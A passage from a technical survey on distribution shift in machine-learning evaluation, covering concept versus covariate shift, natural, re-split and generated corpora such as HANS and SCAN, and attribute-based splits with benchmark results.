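Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered shifts in both parts of the distribution rarer than the others and so hard that they were "impossible to solve". Hupkes and colleagues are less pessimistic, because such a full shift can give an input two conflicting labels only if that input occurs on both sides of the split. A model that moves from English to Finnish reviews, for example, meets almost no text it has already seen with a different label.

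### How common changes in p(y | x) are

When a study changes the domain but not the task, Hupkes and colleagues presume that it investigates a covariate shift unless its authors say otherwise. They acknowledge that changing the domain can also alter p(y | x), so whether the presumption is reasonable depends on how often that happens.

The largest body of evidence comes from tabular data, in which each example is a row of values such as age, education and occupation. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained more than 86,000 model configurations, using 22 methods, on five data sets from the US census and from traffic records. They mostly trained models on data from one place and tested them on data from another. To find out why accuracy fell, they used DISDE, which compares the two places on a shared distribution of inputs. If p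 and q are the input densities in the two places, the shared density is proportional to pq / (p + q), which is high only where both are high. DISDE attributes the part of the drop on this shared distribution to the change in p(y | x), and the rest to the change in p(x).

In 169 pairs of places or periods, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The change in p(y | x) accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of them, although the paper's introduction gives 80% for what appears to be the same count. Liu and colleagues examined seven cases in detail:

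| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to labels given inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
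| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is an artificial shift within California. Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the training data from people aged 25 or under and reversed the proportions for the test data. This rule weights people by age, which is one of the model's inputs, so by the equations above it should produce a pure covariate shift. DISDE's figure of 0% is consistent with this. In the first row, τ is where a person lives. The model's inputs include education and occupation but not the state of the local economy, so where someone lives carries extra information about income. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing variables of this kind explain most of their results.

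The type of shift also affected how well in-distribution accuracy predicted o.o.d. accuracy. Earlier work had found a pattern called accuracy on the line, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have proportionally higher o.o.d. accuracy. A straight line fitted the age shift well (R² = 0.84) and the shift from 2010 to 2017 fairly well (R² = 0.75). For the other five cases, R² was between 0.04 and 0.51.

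*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, revised 2025) expands the study to eight data sets and 45 methods. Changes in p(y | x) were again the most common kind of shift. Algorithms designed to withstand distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones.

These figures are for shifts across space and time that cause substantial harm, and they change with the choice of τ. Liu and colleagues also trained models on the largest demographic group in five widely used tabular benchmarks and tested them on the smallest. They did almost as well as models trained on the smallest group, which suggests that p(y | x) barely differed between the groups.

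Assuming covariate shift would have been wrong for most of the tabular shifts in the study, but the findings do not carry over directly to language. Liu and colleagues expect strong changes in p(y | x) to be less common in text and images, because the words or pixels usually contain most of the information needed to determine the label. That is plausible for a 200-word mascara review, which makes the product obvious, but much less plausible for a three-word review. Covariate shift therefore seems a sensible default assumption for long texts, but a risky one for short texts and for labels that depend on who assigned them.

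### Telling the two apart

An experimenter who splits a labelled data set can check the presumption, for example by training one model to predict the label from x and another to predict it from x and τ, using data from both sides of the split. This check follows from the second equation. If τ improves the predictions, it may carry information about the label that x doesn't. The check isn't conclusive, since a weak model might predict better when given a review's length even though the text already determines it.

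To find where p(y | x) differs between two places, Liu and colleagues train one model for each place, weighting both sets of examples towards the shared distribution. They then fit a small decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions. Between California and Puerto Rico, the largest differences were for college-educated people in business and educational jobs.

The problem is harder for a model already in use, because the new data often have no labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the inputs keep exactly the same distribution and only their relation to the label changes, which makes the shift impossible to detect from unlabelled data. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) partly addresses this problem for studies that carry an estimated effect from one population to another, by using the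 size of the visible covariate shift to bound the invisible change in the conditional distribution. The bound relies on a regularity observed in past data, so it would fail under a pure concept shift.

Labels help identify the kind of shift, but not always conclusively. *WATCH* (2025) tests whether a deployed model's data has undergone only covariate shift. It reweights old examples by an estimate of how much more common each input has become, then checks whether new labelled examples look unusual by comparison. An alarm can mean that p(y | x) has changed or that the estimated weights are inaccurate.

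Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when training and test inputs don't overlap, as in a length split. The measure averages the difference between the training and test versions of p(y | x) over the inputs, but the training distribution doesn't determine p(y | x) for an input that never occurs in it. Hupkes and colleagues' definition avoids this problem in theory because both versions come from the same base distribution, but nobody can verify that they do from the two data sets alone.

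Chen and Xia propose a measure that is always well defined. They match training inputs to test inputs using optimal transport, which keeps the distances between matched inputs small overall, and add a term that makes the best matching unique. The measure is the average difference between the label distributions of the matched inputs. They prove that it can be estimated from labelled samples and use it to bound a model's error on the test distribution.

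However, the new measure doesn't separate the two kinds of shift the way the original definitions do. In the kettle example, 33% of the training distribution and 75% of the test distribution are negative, so any matching must pair at least 42% of the probability with an opposite label. If a pair with different labels counts as 1, the measured concept shift is at least 0.42, even though every review kept its label and the rule depended only on length.

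## Who controls the data and the rule: natural, re-split and generated corpora

How confidently an experimenter can attribute a failure to one property also depends on how the data sets came to differ. Hupkes and colleagues call this the shift source, and distinguish four sources by how much control the experimenter has over the base distribution and the partition rule.

| Shift source | Control over the data | Control over the rule | Example |
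|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | None | None | Older and newer newspaper headlines |
| Re-split natural corpus | None | Full | Translated sentences sorted by length |
| Generated shift | One side, usually the test set | On that side | Ordinary training data, with test sentences built to defeat a shortcut |
| Fully generated | Full | Full | Commands produced by a small grammar |

### Corpora that already differ

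To study a naturally occurring shift, the experimenter uses two existing corpora unchanged. These may come from different websites, periods, groups of people or annotators. For example, Søgaard and colleagues tested headline generators on headlines from 2004. Here τ is the year of publication, and the model whose training rule allowed only the older articles did worse.

Natural shifts are attractive because they can reflect what happens to software in use. A newspaper that had trained its software in 1998 and left it unchanged would probably have seen a similar drop. But a split by year combines the effects of everything that changed in newspapers over that time. The new spelling of "U.S." was one cause of the drop, but to measure its effect separately, an experimenter would have to edit the headlines, and the shift would no longer be natural.

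The boundary between natural and re-split corpora is blurred. Hupkes and colleagues treat dates as a natural dividing line and length as an artificial one, but someone has to choose the year that separates the periods.

### A translation corpus split by length

In a re-split corpus, the texts are natural but the experimenter decides which go in the training set and which in the test set. Hupkes and colleagues' example is a translation corpus with the longer sentences in the test set, but the paper they cite for it, *On Long-Tailed Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Dalmia and colleagues, 2020), sorts validation sentences by how common their words are. BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, was 38.6 for the third of sentences with the most common words and 33.0 for the third with the rarest.

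Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, split an English–Czech corpus by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the Czech sentence, into groups of 1 to 10, 11 to 20, and so on up to 80. They trained a separate model on each group and tested it on news sentences sorted in the same way. In every test group, the two best models were the one trained on the whole corpus and the one trained on sentences of matching length. The models had learned to write translations of a certain length. The one trained on 71 to 80 tokens produced up to ten times too much text when the correct translation had at most ten tokens.

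Earlier, Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that a neural system translated sentences of 60 or more tokens worse than a statistical one did. They grouped only the test sentences by length, so the long sentences might have been harder to translate regardless of the training data. Variš and Bojar also controlled the lengths of the training sentences, and showed that systems also translate short sentences poorly when the training data lack them.

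Variš and Bojar could not control every other difference between the groups. The group with the shortest sentences had 30.9 million sentence pairs and the group with the longest had 0.4 million, which may explain some of the weaker results for models trained on long sentences. Because the rule uses the length of the output, it can also change p(y | x). If an English sentence has one Czech translation of 10 tokens and another of 12, the rule "1 to 10" keeps only the shorter one. A rule on the length of the English sentence would produce a pure covariate shift, but they note that the effect was less clear in earlier work that sorted sentences this way.

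Joining sentences makes a text longer without changing its content. Raunak, Kumar and Metze (2019), in *On Compositionality in Neural Machine Translation*, took 100 sentences that their model translated with a BLEU score of 30.19 and joined them in pairs, and the score fell to 27.50. The model had already translated each sentence alone, so the drop can't come from harder vocabulary or grammar. Variš and Bojar joined training sentences instead. Examples of 51 to 60 tokens built from sentences of 11 to 30 tokens worked about as well as naturally long sentences, but examples built from the shortest sentences did much worse.

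### HANS: tests built to defeat a shortcut

In a generated shift, the experimenter builds one side of the comparison and takes the other from a natural corpus. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy et al., 2019) introduced the best-known case, HANS, a test set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In MNLI, a standard training corpus for the task, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words often does follow from it, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. That check fails when the premise is "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer thanked the judge", which reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it.

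HANS targets this shortcut and two related ones. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) explains that, for each shortcut, HANS contains pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. In the formalism, τ records a pair's origin and whether the shortcut works on it. The training rule accepts all of MNLI, and the test rule accepts the generated pairs.

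Generated sentences differ from MNLI in style, which could lower scores by itself. The pairs on which the shortcut works control for this. If the style were the problem, a model would fail on those pairs too, whereas a model relying on the shortcut would fail only on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, then among the best available. Accuracy barely exceeded 0% in most cases. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a standard BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS overall, and 9.5% on the HANS pairs with shared words but no implication.

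Larger models did better, provided their prompts included worked examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 51.6% on HANS without examples, which is close to chance, and 73.2% with several. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Mistral models and noted that developers rarely publish inference scores for new models. Recent figures therefore tend to come from small models, such as the 52.3% for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable.

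### SCAN: a grammar on both sides

In a fully generated experiment, a program produces all the data. Lake and Baroni's SCAN (2018) pairs commands with action sequences, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In its best-known split, τ is whether a command combines "jump" with other words. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), the training set contains every command without "jump", plus "jump" by itself. The test set contains everything else, such as "run and jump". Other SCAN splits hold out combinations with "turn left" or reserve the longest action sequences for testing. A later version uses a rule computed from the whole data set.

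Lake and Baroni's recurrent network scored 99.8% on a random split of SCAN and 1.2% on the jump split. The same grammar generated both splits, so noisy labels or a change of topic can't explain the gap. The grammar also determines the correct answer for every possible command, so the experimenter knows that p(y | x) is the same in training and test, which is usually an assumption with natural data.

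Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, point out that nothing in the jump split's training data strictly requires a model to answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. Bastings and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, note that the training set contains no evidence that "jump" is a verb. When they added a few commands such as "jump around left thrice" to the training set, accuracy rose quickly. The turn-left split is easier because the action for turning left also occurs in the answers to other training commands.

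Small models trained only on SCAN can still fail completely. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports 0% on the jump split for two-layer transformers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) finetuned the pretrained models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which reached 69% and 78% on the turn-left split but only 12% and 18% on the length split. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct complete answers raised the length scores to at most about 23%.

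Training on other data can remove the difficulty. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a purpose-built system that was trained on randomly generated grammars and then scored 99.6% on SCAN. Researchers also use SCAN to check their methods, as when *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses the jump split to verify its reproduction of an earlier system. As with HANS, these results concern small or specialised models, so the low scores don't show that a leading 2026 model would fail.

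### Shifting one factor in a simulator

The clearest benefit of full control is the ability to change one factor at a time. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated life tests of a motor-driven hinge that unfolds spacecraft parts, and used models to diagnose faults from the sensor records. They tested the models in distribution and on three shifted test sets of 400 records each. One set changes the operating temperature, one uses a different population of hardware units, and one increases sensor noise. In each case, the rest of the simulation stays the same, and all fault types remain equally common.

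The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common classes equal weight.

| Model | No shift | Temperature | Hardware units | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.787 | 0.642 |
| Language model finetuned on labels | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.752 |
| Transformer trained on raw signals | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.506 | 0.737 |

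XGBoost was best without a shift and with new hardware, but worst of these three with more noise. If all the factors had changed together, as they might on a real mission, a single score would have hidden this reversal. Testing noise separately also helped locate the problem. With noisy sensors, XGBoost mistook a deteriorating drive for a faulty sensor in 58% of cases.

Changing one factor in the simulator can change more than one part of the joint distribution. Temperature is one of the model's inputs, so a good model can allow for it. The noise level is not given directly, and when it changes, a reading that used to indicate a faulty sensor may come from a healthy one, so this is probably a full shift. The experimenter also chooses the size of each shift, so the table can't show that noise is generally more harmful than cold. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether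 their results hold for real hardware.

### Whether generated results carry over

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether progress on SCAN helps with natural language. They modified a transformer in four ways to make it handle SCAN better, then trained the same designs to translate German into English. All four modifications included a gate that scales the output of each attention layer, which relates words to each other.

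| Design | SCAN jump split | German–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.4% | 34.64 |
| Gate | 17.2% | 34.28 |
| Gate, with convolutions replacing attention | 25.7% | 33.44 |
| Gate, with attention limited to nearby words | 33.6% | 34.32 |
| Gate, with a learned adjustment for distance | 43.0% | 34.66 |

The design that improved results on SCAN twelvefold gained 0.02 BLEU in translation, which was not statistically significant, and the other three designs translated worse than the standard one. The SCAN figures are best cases, because they come from the settings that worked best on the test set.

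The last design did help when training data were scarce. It improved BLEU by 3.6% to 13.1% on translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala. These are relative gains on very low scores, and the largest was from 4.43 to 5.01. The design that limited attention to nearby words did worse than the standard transformer in all four translation directions, despite scoring ten times as high on SCAN's jump split.

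Chaabouni and colleagues then re-split a natural English–French corpus to resemble SCAN. Some French adjectives come before the noun and others after. In the training set, each of eight nouns appeared with only one adjective. For example, "response" appeared with "specific", which follows the noun in French, but never with "new", which precedes it. The test set paired these nouns with adjectives that take the opposite position, as in "new response". The design with the distance adjustment included both the right noun and the right adjective 14% more often, in relative terms, than the standard transformer. Success on SCAN was therefore more informative about a natural test with a similar rule than about ordinary translation.

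Results on HANS follow a comparable pattern. The method in *UNMASK*, which finds shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less, raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. The method therefore has no benefit for a reader who cares only about data like MNLI.

Models can rank differently on two corpora even when the split rule is similar. In Fu and Liu's results, Qwen beat Llama on SCAN's length split after ordinary finetuning, 18% to 12%, but Llama beat Qwen, 43% to 28%, on a length split of GeoQuery, a set of natural-language questions to a geographic database. Reinforcement learning improved both models on both splits, so the effect of the training method was more consistent across the corpora than the ranking was. Variš and Bojar also found that a shift in length hurt performance on both generated and natural data. Their models copied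 strings of 11 to 15 characters perfectly but never copied strings of 16 to 20 characters correctly, and their translation models did worse as test lengths moved away from training lengths.

The training procedure can affect scores on a controlled split as much as the data does, so a low score may reflect how researchers trained a network as well as what it can learn. Lake and Baroni adapted the jump test to translation by adding the sentence "I am daxy", which contains an invented word, to a set of simple English–French sentence pairs. Their network correctly translated 12.5% of new sentences containing "daxy". Bastings and colleagues reached 70.8% on a similar test with a similar network, using small batches of examples and stopping training early.

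For a claim about natural language, a re-split natural corpus is often a good compromise because it keeps real sentences and lets the experimenter choose the property to split on. However, it limits the amount of usable data. Chaabouni and colleagues had more than 1.6 million sentence pairs for training and validation, but only 659 sentences for testing.

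## Rules over attributes: correlated, rare and unseen values

Most of the splits so far depend on one property, such as length. But a model may also fail because two properties are correlated in the training data. For instance, if one hospital supplied most of the tumour images, a classifier can learn to recognise how that hospital stains its slides. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) define splits by the joint distribution of several such properties, which they call attributes.

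### A new mix of attributes, the same generator

In their framework, each example has an input x and K attributes, y¹ to yᴷ, each with a finite set of possible values. One attribute is the label that the model must predict. The others are nuisance attributes, which should make no difference to the prediction. For a tissue image, the label might be whether it contains a tumour, and a nuisance attribute might be the hospital. The joint distribution factorises into

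p(x, y¹, …, yᴷ) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

The first factor gives the probability of each combination of attributes. The second, the generator, describes what the images with a given combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift changes only the first factor.

This amounts to a weighting rule in which τ is the whole list of attributes, a. Examples with the same attributes get the same weight w(a), so weighting changes the mix of attributes but not the generator. To get a particular mix q(a), an experimenter can set w(a) = q(a) / (M p_base(a)), where M is the largest value of q(a) / p_base(a), so that no weight exceeds 1. This works if every combination of attributes in the mix occurs in the base distribution.

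Whether the generator stays the same depends on which attributes are listed. If a product review's only attribute is its label, the generator differs between software and mascara, because complaints about the two use different words. Adding the product category as an attribute lets the same generator cover both. The framework can therefore describe a shift only once someone has listed everything that changes.

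### Three shifts in nine kinds of image

Wiles and colleagues explain their three shifts with dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn shapes to which they added colours. The model has to predict the shape, and colour is the nuisance attribute. Suppose there are 100 images of each combination of shape and colour. The table shows how many red, green and blue images of each shape a training set might keep.

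| Shape | All images | Spurious correlation | Low-data drift | Unseen data shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 1, 1 | 100, 100, 1 | 100, 100, 0 |
| Heart | 100, 100, 100 | 1, 100, 1 | 100, 100, 1 | 100, 100, 0 |
| Square | 100, 100, 100 | 1, 1, 100 | 100, 100, 1 | 100, 100, 0 |
| Total | 900 | 306 | 603 | 600 |

In each case, the test distribution is uniform over all combinations, so each has probability 1/9. The test images are separate from the training images.

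In a spurious correlation, two attributes are correlated in training but independent in the test distribution. Formally, knowing attribute yᵇ raises the probability of some value of yᵃ:

p_train(yᵃ | yᵇ, other attributes) > p_train(yᵃ | other attributes)

In the table, a third of the training images are red, but 98% of the ellipses are. A classifier that ignores shape and predicts "ellipse" for red, "heart" for green and "square" for blue would be right on 98% of the training images and 33% of the test images.

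Without the six images that break the pattern, shape and colour would predict the training labels equally well, and the data would not show which one the model was supposed to learn. Wiles and colleagues therefore always include at least one counterexample. An experimenter who knows the attributes can reweight the training images to undo the bias, but here the six images would then make up two-thirds of the reweighted training data, and a large network could memorise them.

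In low-data drift, some value v of an attribute is much rarer in training than in testing:

p_train(yᵃ = v) ≪ p_test(yᵃ = v)

Only 0.5% of the training images in the table are blue, compared with 33% of the test images. Colour gives no information about shape, but the model has seen only three blue images in training.

Unseen data shift is the extreme case, with p_train(yᵃ = v) = 0 and p_test(yᵃ = v) > 0. It is also the only one of the three that a true/false partition rule on shape and colour can produce. Wiles and colleagues also require at least two values of the attribute to occur in training. Red and green ellipses in the training data provide some evidence that colour doesn't affect shape, which a model might apply to blue ellipses. If all the training shapes are red, there is no such evidence.

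With two attributes, combining these three shifts can produce any other. The probability of a shape and colour together is p(shape | colour) p(colour). A spurious correlation changes the first factor, and the other two shifts change the second.

All three training sets in the table differ from the test set only by covariate shift, because the shape in a dSprites image is clear whatever its colour. If tissue images are ambiguous, correlating tumours with a hospital would also change p(y | x).

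The uniform test distribution represents every combination, but it also affects how much each failure lowers the score. A classifier that is perfect on red and green and guesses on blue still scores 78%, while one that relies on a spurious correlation scores 33%.

A test set can also reverse the correlation. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, all made with an image generator. In one training set, 97% of the bulldogs are in a desert and 97% of the labradors are on dirt. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on dirt and all the labradors are in the desert. A classifier that relied entirely on background would score 0%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

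Lynch and colleagues also correlate groups of breeds with groups of backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear in training only on dirt or in the jungle, while labradors and corgis appear only in snow or on a beach, and the test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. A small network with ordinary training scored 47.0% on the hardest grouped split and 65.7% on the hardest split that paired single breeds with single backgrounds. The grouped training sets contain no counterexamples to the link between the groups, so the task is partly ill-defined by Wiles and colleagues' standard, although the network's earlier training on ImageNet provided some help.

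### Nineteen methods on six data sets

Wiles and colleagues used the three shifts to compare 19 methods, training more than 85,000 models on six image data sets. Four show simple objects under controlled conditions. The other two, Camelyon17 (tissue images from five hospitals) and iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras), come from *WILDS*. For each data set, they chose a label and a nuisance attribute, then varied the number of counterexamples or rare examples. To create a spurious correlation in Camelyon17, they kept, apart from the counterexamples, only tumour images from some hospitals and only healthy images from the others.

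Different methods did best under different shifts:

- **Spurious correlation:** CycleGAN gave the most consistent gains. It learns to change an image's nuisance attribute while keeping everything else, for example by recolouring a shape, so it can fill in the missing combinations.
- **Low-data drift:** Pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent.
- **Unseen data shift:** Pretraining again did well, as did simple augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images.

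These rankings are averages, and the order varied between data sets. Pretraining was best for unseen values on the simple images but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple data sets but harmful on Camelyon17. Algorithms designed for generalising to new domains rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation.

Difficulty also depended on which attribute was the label. When Wiles and colleagues reversed the roles in dSprites, so that models predicted colour and some shapes were unseen, every method was almost perfect. The two splits have the same formal type, so the type alone is a poor guide to how hard a split will be. They concluded that the best method could not be chosen from the data set alone. Their largest network had 86 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the rankings may not hold for current models.

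### Groups, domains and features

Three other frameworks describe much the same shifts but divide the data differently.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide the data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and attribute, and let the proportions of the groups change. They split the input into core features, which determine the label, and attributes a. Bayes' rule then gives

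p(y | x) = [p(x_core | y) / p(x_core)] · [p(a | y, x_core) / p(a | x_core)] · p(y)

They assume that the first factor is stable. The second factor changes when an attribute is correlated with the label, rare or missing, which covers the three shifts above. The third changes when some labels are rarer than others, for example when a training set contains 900 ellipses and 10 hearts. Yang and colleagues call this class imbalance. Wiles and colleagues did not test it as a separate shift, though their equations can express it because the label is one of the attributes.

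Yang and colleagues score a model by its accuracy on its worst group. This avoids choosing a test distribution, because no mix of the groups can have a higher average error than the worst group. The classifier that guesses on blue images scores 78% on the uniform test but 33% on its worst group.

One study trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. The algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but barely under attribute imbalance and not at all for unseen attributes. One method, DFR, retrains only the final layer of a network on balanced data. On Waterbirds, where the type of bird correlates with the background, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. On Living17, whose test set contains unseen kinds of animals, accuracy fell from 27.7% to 26.3%.

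In the mixtures of *WILDS*, each domain, such as a hospital, keeps its own distribution over inputs and labels, and only the domains' shares change. Experimenters don't have to specify how the domains differ, which is useful for the benchmark's 2,586 Amazon reviewers or its 8,421 code repositories. Two domains can differ in style, subject and even the meaning of a label, whereas Wiles and colleagues would need an attribute for each difference. But a new mixture of hospitals keeps each hospital's own share of tumours, so to link tumours to particular hospitals, an experimenter would have to treat each combination of hospital and label as a separate domain.

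Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, start from two finished data sets and measure how they differ. They assume that the labels are equally common in both and that the rule for labelling an input is the same. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, and let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as colour. The set S contains the values of z that occur in only one of the two data sets, and T contains those that occur in both but with different label probabilities. The measures are

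diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both run from 0 to 1. Applying them to the colours in the dSprites example shows what they leave out. The table also includes two measures from Yang and colleagues: the mutual information between shape and colour, scaled so that 1 means each determines the other, and the entropy of the colours, scaled so that 1 means all the colours present are equally common.

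| Training set | Mutual information | Entropy of colours | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Low-data drift | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen data shift | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 |

The set with rare blue images shows no shift under Ye and colleagues' definitions. Blue occurs in training, so it adds nothing to diversity shift, and it has the same relation to shape as in the test set, so it adds nothing to correlation shift. In practice, Ye and colleagues treat values that almost never occur as absent, which might catch this case. The entropy measure doesn't detect the unseen colour because it includes only the colours that are present. Yang and colleagues therefore check separately for groups missing from training.

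Ye and colleagues' approach doesn't need a list of attributes. They train a network to classify whether an example, together with its label, came from the training or the test set, then estimate the two measures from the network's learned features. In most of the benchmarks they examined, one kind of shift dominated. They also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set built to resemble the original, even though people can hardly see a difference. But the method produces only two numbers, which don't identify which property of the images has shifted.

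They then tested 15 specialised training methods on four data sets dominated by diversity shift. Only one had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training (71.1% versus 70.5%). Most of the methods beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two kinds of shift, so a benchmark with only one kind can be misleading.

### Several shifts at once

In real data, the shifts often occur together. A wildlife camera in a new place may photograph both an unfamiliar background and animals that were rare in training. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extended Wiles and colleagues' framework by applying a different shift to each of several attributes. In the training set of its version of dSprites, for example, each shape has its own colour, the background is always orange or green, and size varies freely. The test set contains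 all 81 combinations of shape, colour, background and size in equal numbers.

They chose three nuisance attributes in each of five data sets. Applying the three shifts singly, in pairs and all together gives 9 + 18 + 6 = 33 training sets per data set. Including three uncontrolled data sets brings the total to 168 pairs of training and test data. They evaluated 26 methods on these pairs, using more than 100,000 models.

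Combining more shifts generally lowered accuracy, but spurious correlation had the largest effect. Adding rare or unseen values to it made almost no difference, and it lowered accuracy more on its own than rare and unseen values did together. This may be partly because the test set is uniform. As in the dSprites example, relying on a spurious correlation can cause errors on most of the test combinations, while failing on one rare or unseen value affects only the combinations that include it. The result also depends on how strong the correlation is, and here only 1% of the training images did not follow it.

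Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even when they were designed for a single shift. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that progress was limited to two kinds of shift, possibly because Jeon and colleagues measured average accuracy over all combinations, which a method can improve without improving accuracy on the worst group.

Augmentation and pretraining did well, as in Wiles and colleagues' experiments. On the five controlled data sets, pretraining raised the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet18, from 62.4% to 81.5%. Without pretraining, four augmentation methods averaged 69.8%. On the three uncontrolled data sets, the augmentation methods without pretraining averaged 51.2%, below ResNet18's 53.9%, although Jeon and colleagues describe augmentation as the best approach on both synthetic and real-world data.

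Some of the data sets were very small. One set of clothing photographs had about 100 training images and 80 test images, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The Shapes3D training sets had 65 images for spurious correlation and 624 for low-data drift, so a direct comparison would be unfair. To compare the difficulty of the shifts, Jeon and colleagues equalised the sizes and relied mainly on dSprites and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

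### Choosing the type and size of a shift

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, automate the construction of such training sets. Their tool takes an annotated data set, a desired size n and three numbers between 0 and 1. For images with two shapes and two colours, the numbers are the share in which shape and colour "agree" (d_sc), the share with the first shape (d_ls) and the share with the first colour (d_cs). A value of 0.5 means no shift. The tool solves linear equations to find how many images it needs from each combination of shape and colour, then samples them.

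Solving the equations for two shapes and two colours gives the number of images with both the first shape and the first colour:

n₁₁ = n (d_sc + d_ls + d_cs − 1) / 2

A training set of 1,000 images with balanced shapes and colours and 90% agreement between them has 450 images of each matching pair (n₁₁ = 450) and 50 of each mismatched pair.

The three settings are not fully independent. If 90% of the images agree and 70% have the first shape, the two colours can't be equally common, because the equations would give one group −50 images. In general, d_ls and d_cs can differ by at most 1 − d_sc. When the spurious correlation is strong, an imbalance in the labels therefore comes with a similar imbalance in the attribute, and an experiment can't vary the two separately.

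Jiang and Teney built the tool to produce many data sets with different mixtures of shifts. They trained a selector on these to predict which of five training algorithms would suit a new data set, given only its size, dimensions and a description of its shifts. Choosing algorithms this way gave lower worst-group error than using the same algorithm for every data set. This partly answers Wiles and colleagues' conclusion that nobody could choose a method in advance, though the selector may not work for shifts unlike those it was trained on.

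### The need for annotated attributes

To build any of these attribute-based splits, someone must record the attributes of every example. With drawn shapes, the program that makes the images supplies them. Elsewhere, annotation is expensive, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. CelebA has roughly 200,000 photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as smiling and black hair. If each attribute is either present or absent, there are about a trillion possible combinations. Jeon and colleagues used gender as the label and only three other attributes, because the remaining attributes left too few images in some combinations.

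Some combinations of attribute values don't exist. In iWildCam, not every animal occurs at every location, so reweighting the photographs can't make animal and location independent and uniform. Unrecorded attributes can also change along with the chosen ones. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a training set of older women and younger men, in which skin tone may vary in ways the experimenter hasn't controlled.

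Class labels can sometimes stand in for attributes when choosing between trained models, although this doesn't help with building a split. On average across six of Yang and colleagues' data sets, selecting the model with the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below the best available, compared with 15.0 points below when selecting by overall accuracy.

Jeon and colleagues tried two substitutes for annotation. They added noise, snow or distortion to some CelebA photographs and treated each effect as an attribute, which may give an unfair advantage to augmentation methods that include similar effects. They also used another network to sort the photographs into six clusters by appearance, and held out two for testing. In tabular data, position in feature space can serve as the property. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026)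 searched the feature spaces of 40 data sets for connected regions where models did badly, and used those regions as test data. Clusters and regions require no annotation, but it is often hard to describe what distinguishes the test examples.

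## Rules computed from the whole data set or from a model

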